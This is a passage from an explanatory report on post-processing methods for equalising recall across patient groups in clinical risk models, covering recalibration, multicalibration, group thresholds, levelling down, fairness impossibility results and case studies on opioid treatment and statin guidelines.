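The spread of the scores also affects recall. An overconfident model gives scores that are too extreme, and correcting it pulls them towards the middle. When the threshold is well above the prevalence, this correction tends to lower recall because some high scores drop below the threshold.

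Recalibration is still the best first step when the scores are wrong, even if it widens the recall gap, because every later decision about thresholds depends on what the scores mean. Pleiss and colleagues note that recalibrating after equalising errors would undo the equality, because it changes the scores. The hospital should therefore recalibrate, measure the gap again, and only then consider separate thresholds for each group.

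Recalibration can't correct errors in the recorded diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnose the condition in group B, its recorded rate will be too low, and fitting the scores to that rate will lower B's scores and miss more of its cases. As with group thresholds, the hospital needs to know each new patient's group.

### Multicalibration

Scores can be calibrated by race and by sex but still be miscalibrated for Black women, or for a group that few people would think to check, such as women over 70 who take insulin and live alone. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration to address this in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires the scores to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in every sufficiently large group that a specified type of rule can pick out from the patients' data. The rules might be combinations of up to four characteristics,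 or small decision trees. The groups can overlap, and the rules need not use race or sex.

The algorithm repeats a simple correction:

1. Take a group and a narrow range of scores, for instance the patients in that group who score about 15%.
2. Compare their average score with the share who have the condition.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift those patients' scores to remove the difference.
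4. Continue until no group and score range needs correcting.

Correcting the scores for one group can disturb those of an overlapping group, but the process still ends. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks, so only a limited number are possible. For the same reason, multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy, measured by the squared error of the scores.

This method can require a lot of data. The theoretical bound on the number of patients grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies it by about 2.8. Checking all the groups can also take a lot of computing time.

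Better scores don't necessarily equalise recall, as the example of the two clinics showed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this and deliberately chose calibration over equal error rates. Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They think a predictor should identify differences in risk within both populations, even though this may produce more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews. They suggest that someone could apply an equal-error correction to multicalibrated scores afterwards. A hospital could therefore improve its scores first, then set group thresholds if it still wanted them.

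### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition than multicalibration and takes less data to meet. It requires the average score in each identifiable group to match the observed frequency of the outcome in that group, but doesn't require them to match at every score level. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a practical algorithm for achieving this, Multiaccuracy Boost, which treats the original model as a black box.

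The algorithm trains a second, simple model, called the auditor, to predict the first model's errors. The auditor might be a shallow decision tree, and it learns from a modest sample of patients with known outcomes. If it finds a pattern, such as scores that are too low for patients with certain blood results, the algorithm adjusts the scores of patients who fit the pattern and runs the audit again. It audits patients who score above and below 0.5 separately, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes. It stops when the auditor finds no substantial pattern.

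The auditor and the final correction work without group labels, but they need other data that differ between groups. A hospital that receives only a score from its supplier therefore has to link that score to the patients' records.

One test used 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 60 characteristics for each. The researchers invented a disease whose relation to those characteristics differed by age and sex. They trained a model on 32,000 people and the auditor on 4,000, using neither age nor sex as an input. After adjustment, the error rate among older women, the smallest group, fell from 36.8% to 26.5%. The overall rate fell from 18.9% to 16.0%, and no group's rate rose. Training a separate model for each group on the same 4,000 people gave an error rate of 37.6% for older women.

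This is encouraging for groups that nobody has recorded, but the disease was artificial and the measure was total error, not recall. The accompanying "do no harm" guarantee still allows the error rate in an audited group to triple, plus a further margin. Kim and colleagues call this bound very pessimistic, but in their test on recognising sex from face images, the error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3% while the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%.

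The guarantee also concerns errors at a threshold of 0.5, so it offers little protection when a condition is rare and the hospital acts at 0.20. In the comparison by Dang and colleagues, the method badly damaged performance on medical data with rare outcomes.

### FACT and GSTAR

Two other methods start from the counts of correct and incorrect decisions in each group and search for a better set of counts. Both minimise a sum of this form:

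(overall error rate)² + λ × (recall gap)²

The analyst chooses λ, the weight given to the gap between patient groups. At zero, the gap has no effect on the adjustment, and at a very high value, removing the gap takes priority over almost any loss of accuracy.

*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) works with eight counts, the true and false positives and negatives in each of two groups. It finds the best counts that the existing decisions could produce, then calculates how often to change decisions at random in each group to reach them. It uses only the flags, so it ignores the difference between a patient who scores 0.19 and one who scores 0.01. Raising recall in B this way adds many false positives, as it did when the hospital had no scores and flagged half of B's unflagged patients at random. FACT is more useful as a diagnostic, because it can plot the lowest possible error for each size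 of gap before anyone chooses an adjustment. It was tested on synthetic and income data.

*Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) introduces GSTAR, a method that fits a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to the scores of cases and non-cases in each group. It uses these curves to calculate recall and the false positive rate at any threshold. It then adjusts the group thresholds step by step until the sum of the classification error and a penalty for unequal recall stops falling. The calculation is fast, and the analyst can add a penalty for unequal false positive rates.

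The curves are less reliable when they are estimated from little data. If group B has 20 cases, one of the four curves is estimated from only 20 scores, and Dang and colleagues suggest this is why GSTAR performed poorly when the disadvantaged group was small. Jang and colleagues also describe a version with a single threshold for all patients, which doesn't require knowing a new patient's group, but they acknowledge that it is less fair and less accurate.

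Both methods also have the same weakness as accuracy when the condition is rare. Of the five rules compared earlier for the invented cohort, the one with 60% recall in both groups has the lowest sum at every value of λ, although it misses 160 more cases than the shared threshold. A hospital that uses either method should count each missed case as several false alarms in the error term, for example as four if the threshold is 0.20.

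### Transforming and reordering scores

Some adjustments are meant to balance how well the model ranks patients from different groups. The simplest check compares the AUROC in each group. A stricter one measures how often a case in group B scores higher than a healthy patient in group A, and how often a case in group A scores higher than a healthy patient in group B.

A transformation that keeps B's patients in the same order can't change the AUROC within B, but it can change how they rank against patients in A. Improving the order within B is harder because the hospital needs new information about the patients. Random changes would make the ranking worse.

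Even perfect ranking doesn't ensure equal recall at a threshold. Suppose every healthy patient scores 0.05, every case in group A scores 0.30 and every case in group B scores 0.15. Every case then scores higher than every healthy patient, within and across groups, so all of these ranking measures are perfect. But at a threshold of 0.20, recall is 100% in A and 0% in B. Ranking measures miss this difference because they average over all comparisons between patients, and don't measure the share of cases that score above a particular threshold.

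Matching the distributions of scores doesn't equalise recall either. The hospital could give each patient in B the score of the patient at the same percentile in A. The shared threshold would then flag 21.5% of each group, which is 430 patients in B. Recall in B would be about 71%, leaving a gap of 9 points. Matching the distributions equalises the share of patients flagged, but it guarantees equal recall only if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups and prevalence is the same.

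How patients from different groups rank against each other matters when staff work down a single list. In that case, the transformation should use recall itself, as the procedure for filling k places does.

### Matching a method to a situation

| Situation | Method | Effect on the recall gap | Needed for each new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital has decided on equal recall and has the scores | Group thresholds | Closes it, apart from sampling error | Score and group |
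| The same score means different risks in different groups | Recalibration within each group | May narrow, leave or widen it | Score and group |
| Scores are wrong in many overlapping groups, and the hospital has a lot of data | Multicalibration | May narrow, leave or widen it | Score and the data that define the groups |
| Group membership is missing, and the condition is fairly common | Multiaccuracy Boost | No guarantee | Score and other patient data |
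| Staff have time to review borderline patients | A band around the threshold, with chart review instead of automatic flips | Depends on the band and the reviewers | Score and chart |
| True cases must have the same average score, and the scores must stay calibrated | Calibrated equalised odds | May leave, reverse or widen it | Score, group and a random number |
| Each group has plenty of cases, and some gap is acceptable | GSTAR, with extra weight on missed cases | Narrows as λ rises | Score and group |
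| A committee wants to see the trade-off before it chooses | FACT, as a diagnostic | None by itself | Nothing |
| Staff work down one ranked list | Score transformation based on recall | Closes it, apart from sampling error | Score and group |

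## The cost in accuracy, calibration and false alarms

Closing a recall gap changes which patients are flagged, so it also changes how many cases the hospital misses and how many false alarms it raises. In the invented cohort, the hospital could lower group B's threshold until B's recall matched group A's. It could instead raise A's threshold until A's recall fell to B's, or keep the number of flags at 2,020 and move some of them from A to B. All three options close the gap completely, but their effects on missed cases and false alarms are very different.

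### One gap closed in three ways

| | Shared threshold | Lower B's threshold | Raise A's threshold | Keep 2,020 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in A / B | 80% / 60% | 80% / 80% | 60% / 60% | about 75% / 75% |
| Cases found | 760 | 800 | 600 | about 750 |
| Cases missed | 240 | 200 | 400 | about 250 |
| False alarms | 1,260 | 1,476 | 820 | about 1,270 |
| Flags | 2,020 | 2,276 | 1,420 | 2,020 |
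| Precision | 37.6% | 35.1% | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 83.2% | 87.8% | 84.8% |

Lowering B's threshold to 0.12 cuts B's precision from 40% to 29% and its accuracy from 87.0% to 78.2%. Staff have 256 more flags to check, an increase of about 13%. Before the change, they checked 2.5 flagged patients in B for every case they found. Among the newly flagged patients, they check 6.4 for every case.

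This option leaves the scores unchanged, so it doesn't harm calibration. However, about 37% of flagged patients in A have the condition, compared with 29% in B, and a nurse who sees only the flag won't know about this difference unless someone tells her.

Raising group A's threshold to 0.35 removes flags from 600 patients, 160 of whom have the condition, and benefits nobody in group B. Yet this option has the fewest false alarms and the highest precision and accuracy in the table, so a report that gave only those figures and the recall gap would make it look like the best choice.

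To keep the total at 2,020 flags, the hospital has to move about 180 of them from A to B, as in the procedure for filling k places. It then misses about 40 more cases in A, but accuracy hardly changes, so the adjustment looks almost harmless if judged by accuracy alone.

### Why accuracy usually falls when recall rises

Suppose a hospital newly flags k patients whose average risk is r. The model was wrong about the k × r patients who have the condition and is now right about them. It was right about the other k × (1 − r) and is now wrong. The number of correct decisions therefore changes by

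k × r − k × (1 − r) = k(2r − 1)

This is positive only when r is above 50%. Removing flags reverses the sign. The formula reproduces each accuracy figure in the table, starting from 8,500 correct decisions:

- Lowering B's threshold flags 256 patients with an average risk of 15.6%, which changes the total by 256 × (0.3125 − 1) = −176.
- Raising A's threshold removes flags from 600 patients with an average risk of 26.7%, which adds 280 correct decisions.
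- Keeping 2,020 flags costs 120 correct decisions in B and adds 100 in A, a net loss of 20.

If a model is calibrated and its threshold is below 50%, patients just under the threshold are more likely to be healthy than sick. Lowering the threshold to find more sick patients therefore reduces accuracy, whichever group they belong to. Flagging a patient improves net benefit only if their risk is above the hospital's own threshold of 20%. Accuracy can rise along with recall if the original threshold is very high, or if the scores badly underestimate risk in the group where more patients are flagged.

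The effect on accuracy also depends on prevalence. Flores and colleagues warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. In group B, lowering the threshold raises recall by 20 points and the false positive rate by 12 points. At 10% prevalence, accuracy falls by 8.8 points. If half the patients had the condition, the same changes in recall and false positive rate would raise accuracy by 4 points. A hospital therefore can't predict its own loss of accuracy from the figures of a study in which the condition was much more common.

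### Levelling down

Raising A's threshold is an example of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness software tends to do this by default. A rule that recall must be equal doesn't specify what the common recall should be, and developers usually have the software choose whatever gives the highest accuracy. Changing the decisions the model was least sure about, in both groups, reduces accuracy the least, so the software flags more borderline patients in B and fewer in A.

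The paper uses the example of a lung cancer model with lower recall for Black patients. The developer first flags more Black patients with borderline scores and accepts that this causes more false alarms. At some point there are too many false alarms to keep doing this. If a recall gap remains, the developer can still shrink it by removing flags from white patients, but doctors would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

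Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on data about income and credit. In both, the software narrowed the gap by raising the rate for one sex and lowering it for the other. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering average recall for every group. These results are not clinical evidence, and the toolkit examples changed the training or the data rather than the model's output. But they do show that a shrinking gap does not prove that anyone is better served. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which would be zero for each of the three options in the cohort.

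The paper's definition of levelling down depends on whether one group's loss is needed for the other's gain. If the hospital can handle only 2,020 flags, it must give A fewer to give B more, so gaining the 30 cases in B requires losing the 40 in A. That may not be worthwhile, but it isn't levelling down. If the hospital has staff to spare, the same change is partly levelling down, because the hospital could have given B the extra flags without taking any from A.

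Philosophers disagree about whether levelling down is ever good in itself. A strict egalitarian, who values equality regardless of its effects, could say that it is. Mittelstadt and colleagues think its later effects can sometimes justify it. For example, during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone to press for equal access. A hospital that suspended a tool until the supplier improved it for group B would be doing something similar. Quietly missing 160 more cases every year would not be comparable, because it would not push the supplier to act.

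Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group, such as a recall of at least 70%. In the cohort, this would lower B's threshold to 0.16 and leave A's at 0.20. B's recall would rise to 70%, A's would stay at 80%, and the hospital would find 20 more cases but also raise 94 more false alarms. Accuracy would be 84.3%. Some of the gap in recall would remain, but no patient would lose a flag. A minimum of 80% would give the same result as lowering B's threshold to 0.12.

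In tests on income data, the method worked as intended. As the required minimum rose, the share of women with a favourable prediction increased until it matched the share of men, and then both increased together. Levelling up typically reduced accuracy more than ordinary equalisation did for the same gap, as the formula for correct decisions would suggest. The published curves show the share selected and the true negative rate on the data used for fitting, but not recall, because there were too few positive cases to draw a clear curve. Setting a minimum rate also doesn't establish whether the additional flags do more good than harm, so a hospital still has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one case.

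Levelling down can also happen after a system is in use. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts for opportunities to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system improved the agreed measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement set no minimum for total views. A hospital can avoid this by setting a target for cases found in each group as well as a limit on the gap between groups.

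### What cannot be equal at the same time

Even a hospital with unlimited staff can't equalise every measure. A well-known proof of this came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, compared precision instead and replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both races.

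Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two are linked. If p is the prevalence in a group and PPV is the precision, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × recall

In a group of N patients with prevalence p, the model finds N × p × recall cases and raises (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for each one. Dividing the total false alarms by the N × (1 − p) patients without the condition gives the formula for the false positive rate. For group B with a threshold of 0.12, there are 396 / 160 = 2.475 false alarms per case found, so the false positive rate is 0.111 × 2.475 × 0.80 = 22%.

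Suppose that prevalence is 10% in one group and 20% in another, and that the model has 80% recall and 40% precision in both. The formula gives a false positive rate of 13% in the first group and 30% in the second. If the hospital instead set recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 15% in both groups, precision would be 37% in the first and 57% in the second. When prevalence differs, any two of precision, recall and the false positive rate can be equal across the groups, but all three can't be unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no cases.

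In the Florida court records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A tool with equal precision for both groups was therefore bound to have unequal error rates, and adjusting the threshold could not have equalised both. This doesn't show that the tool was fair, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

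Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have the condition get the same average score in each group.

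All three can hold only if prevalence is the same in both groups or the model predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the prevalence, p. If cases score m₁ on average and non-cases score m₀, then

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Once m₁ and m₀ are fixed, only one value of p solves this equation, so two groups with the same averages must have the same prevalence. The exception is perfect prediction (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0), which works for any p. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem also applies to risk estimates that doctors make without a computer.

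The invented cohort has 10% prevalence in both groups, so neither result rules out equality between them. Equal prevalence doesn't guarantee it, though. Giving every patient a score of 10% is the one sure way to meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions, but it would help nobody. When the hospital lowers B's threshold, B has a higher false positive rate than A because the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in B, a problem that better data could fix.

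Equal recall is compatible with calibrated scores, although people sometimes cite these theorems as if they ruled it out. A hospital can have both, whatever the prevalence, by setting a separate threshold for each group, because this doesn't change the scores. The hospital gives up the single threshold, and when prevalence differs between groups, precision, false positive rates or both will also differ.

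### The accounting identity

The impossibility results describe perfect equality, which no hospital will have anyway. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the remaining differences must be. Their equation applies to any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within each group. With groups A and B, it is

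gap in scores among cases + gap in scores among non-cases + miscalibration between groups = mean squared error × (B's share of cases − B's share of non-cases)

Each term on the left has a weight, which is larger where there are many patients and both groups are well represented. "Miscalibration between groups" means that patients in A and B with the same score have different risks. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

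If prevalence in group B were 20% instead of 10%, B would have 400 of the 1,200 cases (33%) and 1,600 of the 8,800 non-cases (18%), a difference of about 0.15. With a mean squared error of 0.08, the budget would be about 0.012. An adjustment that left the error unchanged could only move this amount between the terms on the left. A better model with half the error would halve the budget.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are more compatible than people assume, although a particular fairness measure can still conflict with accuracy. In their COMPAS experiments, models with more information had a smaller budget. Fairness methods tended to reduce one kind of difference but increase another, and to increase the total.

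A second version of the equation applies to flags. It shows what happens in the invented cohort when the hospital lowers B's threshold:

| Difference, B minus A | Shared threshold | B's threshold at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −20 points | 0 |
| False positive rate | −5 points | +7 points |
| Precision | +2.8 points | −8.4 points |
| Share of unflagged patients who have the condition | +2.2 points | +0.2 points |

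Because prevalence is equal, the budget is zero and the weighted differences in each column add up to zero. With the shared threshold, B's lower recall and lower false positive rate offset its higher precision and larger share of cases among unflagged patients. After the change, B's higher false positive rate offsets its lower precision.

A zero budget is therefore little evidence of whether patients are treated fairly. The differences can be positive or negative and cancel out, so the budget can be zero even when the recall gap is large. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and say they intend their equation as a description, not as a claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable. A hospital worried about missed cases in group B still has to check recall directly.

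Their notion of accuracy also differs from the share of correct decisions. Suppose staff assign each flagged patient the average risk of flagged patients, and everyone else the average risk of unflagged patients. Raising A's threshold would then increase the mean squared error from 0.0707 to 0.0728, even though the share of correct decisions would rise from 85.0% to 87.8%. The squared error would increase because the flags would carry less information about who is ill.

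### Heart-risk scores under treatment guidelines

When a guideline tells doctors to act at a particular risk, a loss of calibration can change who gets treated. Under the American statin guidelines, doctors consider treatment when a patient's ten-year risk is above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment when it is above 20%. In their statin study, Pfohl and colleagues found that penalising unequal error rates in training distorted these risk scores. A separate experiment, on 25,619 people from six long-running American heart studies, compared such a penalty with recalibration within each group.

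The researchers trained an ordinary model that used race and sex, a recalibrated version of it, and several versions with a penalty for unequal error rates at the two thresholds. They then estimated the actual risk of people scoring exactly at each threshold, which would ideally equal the score, so that people scoring 7.5% would have a 7.5% risk.

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
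|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated in each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are for the whole population. The penalised model overestimated risk at the lower threshold and greatly underestimated it at the higher one. The interval around the 43.6% is wide, from about 33% to 54%, but even its lower end is far above 20%. Someone with a one-in-three chance of a heart attack or stroke could have received a score below the level for intensive treatment.

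This did not show up in the AUROC, the usual summary of ranking, which was 0.827 for the ordinary model and 0.822 for the penalised one. A developer who checked only the AUROC and the error rates would have concluded that making the model fairer had barely reduced its performance.

The penalty brought the error rates closer together. At 7.5%, the standard deviation of false positive rates across Black and non-Black men and women fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Recalibration made the scores more accurate at 7.5% in every group, but the standard deviation of the share of cases missed rose from 2.0 to 3.8 points. A committee that looked only at error rates would have rejected the recalibrated model, even though it followed the guideline more closely.

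At the 20% threshold, the overall figure after recalibration was excellent, but among Black men the error went from an overestimate of about 3 points to an underestimate of about 7. The estimate for Black men is very uncertain because the researchers had only 2,562 people for recalibration, few of whom were at high risk. Recalibrating a small group can evidently add error.

The guideline's thresholds are also less exact than they look. An expert committee chose 7.5% after comparing the heart attacks and strokes that statins prevent with the new cases of diabetes they cause. If it had counted the two as equally bad, the threshold would have been about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high ones. Treating people at 4.2% is therefore not obviously harmful. It is much harder to defend leaving people with a risk of 35% or 40% below the threshold for intensive treatment.

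This experiment changed how the model was trained rather than adjusting its output afterwards. Separate thresholds would have left the displayed risks intact but still departed from the guideline, because doctors would have started treatment at different levels of risk in different groups. When a decision has an agreed risk threshold, recalibration is the safer adjustment, and any remaining recall gap needs a justification that the guideline doesn't already cover.

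### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Surprisingly, Rodolfa and colleagues found that equalising recall barely reduced accuracy in four programmes with limited places. One was the mental health service for people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County. The others covered housing inspections in San Jose, pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and teachers' funding appeals on an American website. Before adjustment, recall was higher for the better-served group in all four programmes. In the Johnson County service, it was about 50% higher for white people.

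Each programme had a fixed number of places, and the researchers measured accuracy as precision among the people selected. In their first test of the jail programme, equalising recall lowered the models' precision by an average of 0.0006, or about 0.3 fewer correct selections on a list of 500 people. Across the four programmes, no average difference was larger than one percentage point, and chance could explain all of these differences.

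Rodolfa and colleagues point out that precision, overall recall and accuracy rise and fall together when the list has a fixed length. Precision is the number of cases found divided by the length of the list, and overall recall is the same number divided by the total number of cases. Both divisors are constant, and each extra case found also adds exactly two correct decisions. A fixed list also prevents the 256 extra flags that were the main drawback of lowering B's threshold.

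The loss on a fixed list depends on the people who swap places:

change in cases found = number swapped × (average risk of those added − average risk of those removed)

In the invented cohort, the hospital replaces about 180 patients from group A with the same number from group B. Those added have an average risk of 16.7%, compared with 22.2% for those removed, so the programme finds about 30 more cases in B and about 40 fewer in A. Overall, it finds 10 fewer cases, and precision falls from 37.6% to 37.1%. This small fall reflects the net loss of cases but doesn't show how many places moved from A to B.

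The jail programme did even better than the cohort, presumably because the people who swapped places had almost the same risk. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a short list sets a high threshold, with true cases common just above and just below it, so a small shift is enough to equalise recall. They expected the adjustment to reduce precision more on longer lists, since the programme would have to reach further down to find each additional case. But when they varied the length of the list in Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment.

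This is good evidence that a programme with limited places can often equalise recall with little loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a sepsis alert or a screening tool, where lowering a threshold increases the total number of flags. The models tested in the four programmes were also useful for both groups. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where the available data predict the outcome much less well for one group.

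Outside fixed lists, the losses in accuracy vary widely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compared several models on data from different fields, in tests that equalised the share of people selected instead of recall. In one evaluation, three models closed 96% to 97% of the gap, but one lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and another lost only 1.0. On MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, the losses ranged from 7.1 to 13.3 points. Because the tests did not equalise recall, and part of the loss came from changing what the models were optimising, these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by equalising recall. They suggest, however, that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of fairness rule.

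The loss can also be large when the number of places is fixed. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, proved that the loss from equal opportunity can be arbitrarily large when a programme has much less information about one group. As an extreme example, suppose two groups each have 10,000 people and 100 cases, and the programme has 100 places. The model identifies every case in group A but can't tell who is a case in group B. Without a fairness rule, the programme gives every place to A and finds 100 cases. To equalise recall, it has to give 99 places to people picked at random from B and one to A, and it finds about two cases in total.

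No real model is this lopsided, but the direction is realistic. When places are strictly limited, equalising recall can send most of them to the group the hospital knows least about. Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest a softer rule that counts, for each group, only the cases the programme could have found by giving that group every place. In the example, that is 100 cases in A and one in B. The programme would then give 50 places to each group and find about 50 cases, nearly all of them in A. That is still only half of what it could have found. The 99 other sick people in B would be better served by a model that could recognise them.

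## Results on single clinical tasks

In studies with tens of thousands of real patient records, setting a separate threshold for each group has brought recall to within about one percentage point of equality. In small datasets, a few patients can change the result. Researchers also tried to equalise different measures across the studies, and in one study, separate thresholds sharply lowered recall for the group at highest risk.

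### Which groups had lower recall

In 2021, researchers used records from two health systems to test a program that searches clinical notes for signs of opioid misuse. The program missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among white patients, a recall gap of 15 points. Recalibrating its output removed the gap without a substantial rise in false positives. Among the missed patients, Black patients had higher risk scores for readmission and death than white patients, so the gap in harm was probably wider than the gap in recall.

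Several larger studies found lower recall in groups that people usually consider better off. In their depression study, Dang and colleagues trained the same kind of model, a logistic regression, on four populations:

| Dataset | People | With depression | Balanced accuracy | Recall, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN, young Americans at risk of maltreatment | 911 | 363 | 62.1% | 41.0 points |
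| FUUS, French university students | 4,184 | 528 | 61.5% | Not significant |
| NHANES, a survey of the American population | 36,259 | 3,168 | 71.9% | 16.7 points |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 18,112 | 72.9% | 11.2 points |

In NHANES, recall was also 25 points higher for people on low incomes than for people on high incomes. Models of opioid treatment and of low birth weight had recall more than 20 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

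In each of these comparisons, the group with higher recall also had the outcome more often, as expected from inframarginality. Equalising recall would therefore mean flagging more men, richer people and white patients, or fewer women, poorer people and Black patients. A hospital that adopts equal recall to help an under-served group should first check whether its own model has lower recall for that group.

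### Dropping out of opioid treatment

The most detailed results come from the opioid-treatment study by Wang and colleagues, which used American records of 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment with methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone that ended between 2015 and 2019. From 25 facts recorded at admission, their models predicted whether a patient would drop out and, separately, whether the patient would stay for more than 180 days. All four types of model performed modestly. The best, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.69 for predicting dropout.

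The researchers then used Threshold Optimizer to bring recall and false positive rates together across groups. For dropping out, the best model changed as follows:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 55.6% | 62.2% | 78.6% | 61.7% |
| False positive rate | 30.1% | 37.1% | 56.9% | 38.4% |

The adjustment cut the recall gap from 23 points to less than one, and overall accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 62.4%. These figures don't show the large drop in recall for Black patients. Of every 1,000 Black patients who went on to drop out, the model flagged 786 before the adjustment and 617 after it.

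Whether that is a loss depends on what a flag leads to. Wang and colleagues mention appointment reminders, help with transport and coaching from people who have been through treatment. If a flag leads to such support, 169 of those 1,000 patients lose it. If it leads to closer supervision that patients would rather avoid, Black patients gain, because the model flags far fewer of those who would not have dropped out.

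The recall that both groups shared after adjustment also varied between models for no clinical reason. With logistic regression, both groups ended with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of about 57%. Before adjustment, the false positive rate for White patients was 35%.

The researchers counted patients as dropping out only if they stopped coming. Patients whom the clinic expelled for breaking rules, or who went to prison or died, counted as not dropping out. Flagging any of them therefore counts as a false alarm, although some may have needed help just as much as those who stopped coming.

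### When the neural network did not respond

Threshold Optimizer worked well on three of the four models but not on the neural network. The network's recall gap between Black and white patients fell from 24.6 points to 14.3 for predictions of dropout, but rose from 21.4 points to 21.9 for predictions of stays beyond 180 days.

Wang and colleagues suggest that changing the thresholds had little effect because the network's scores clustered near 0 and 1. This explanation is not very convincing, because clustered scores still rank patients, and the network ranked patients within each racial group about as well as logistic regression did. A threshold of 0.98 can separate patients as well as one of 0.40 if the scores have enough decimal places.

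The published figures are also inconsistent. After the adjustment, the network's recall and false positive rates for staying in treatment imply an accuracy of about 65%, but Wang and colleagues report 61.9%. The same calculation gives almost exactly the accuracy they report before the adjustment. An error in fitting or reporting therefore seems at least as likely as a limit of the method. Reweighing the training data, which requires retraining, reduced the network's gap for dropping out to about half a point.

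### Moving one threshold for everybody

*Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction* (Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan, 2024) kept one threshold for everybody and moved it until two groups had similar recall and false positive rates. It required overall recall of at least 70% and accuracy of at least 50%.

Their data came from a 2020 American survey of drug use, with 32,893 people aged 12 and over. Only 207 had opioid use disorder, and 41 of those were in the test set. The researchers trained two versions of a neural network that differed in the training procedure. One ranked people much better than the other, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.86. These are the results of choosing the threshold to equalise error rates between men and women, converted from percentages to counts:

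| | Men found, of 14 | Women found, of 27 | False alarms, of 6,538 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker network, before | 1 | 8 | 35 |
| Weaker network, after | 12 | 23 | about 2,700 |
| Stronger network, before | 8 | 21 | 175 |
| Stronger network, after | 11 | 22 | about 325 |

Both networks ended with nearly equal recall across patient groups. The weaker one did this by flagging about two-fifths of the people without the disorder. It raised roughly 100 extra false alarms for each extra case it detected, compared with about 37 for the stronger one. The two networks started with similar recall gaps, and model quality affected the number of false alarms far more than the size of the gap did.

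A very low threshold will close almost any recall gap, because it pushes recall towards its maximum of 100%. To equalise error rates between people who had never married and everyone else, the procedure lowered the stronger network's threshold to 0.6%. The network then found all 41 cases, but it also flagged about a third of the people without the disorder.

The best threshold also depended on the characteristic. For the stronger network it was 22.7% for sex, 5.9% for race and 45.6% for income, so the same person could be flagged under one threshold and not another. Yaseliani and colleagues combined the answers in a weighted vote, which gives each person one answer but no longer follows the threshold that equalised error rates for any particular characteristic.

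### The size of the reductions

The table compares the recall gaps in the two opioid studies before and after adjustment. For age, the gap is between the age groups with the highest and lowest recall. "Trees" is the best model in the treatment study.

| Outcome, groups and model | Gap before | Gap after | Points removed | Share removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out, Black and white, trees | 23.0 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 97% | −0.2 |
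| Dropping out, Hispanic and non-Hispanic, trees | 17.1 | 0.3 | 16.8 | 99% | +0.1 |
| Dropping out, three age groups, trees | 14.5 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 98% | −0.1 |
| Dropping out, Black and white, neural network | 24.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 42% | Unclear |
| Staying 180 days, Black and white, trees | 23.5 | 0.5 | 23.1 | 98% | −3.2 |
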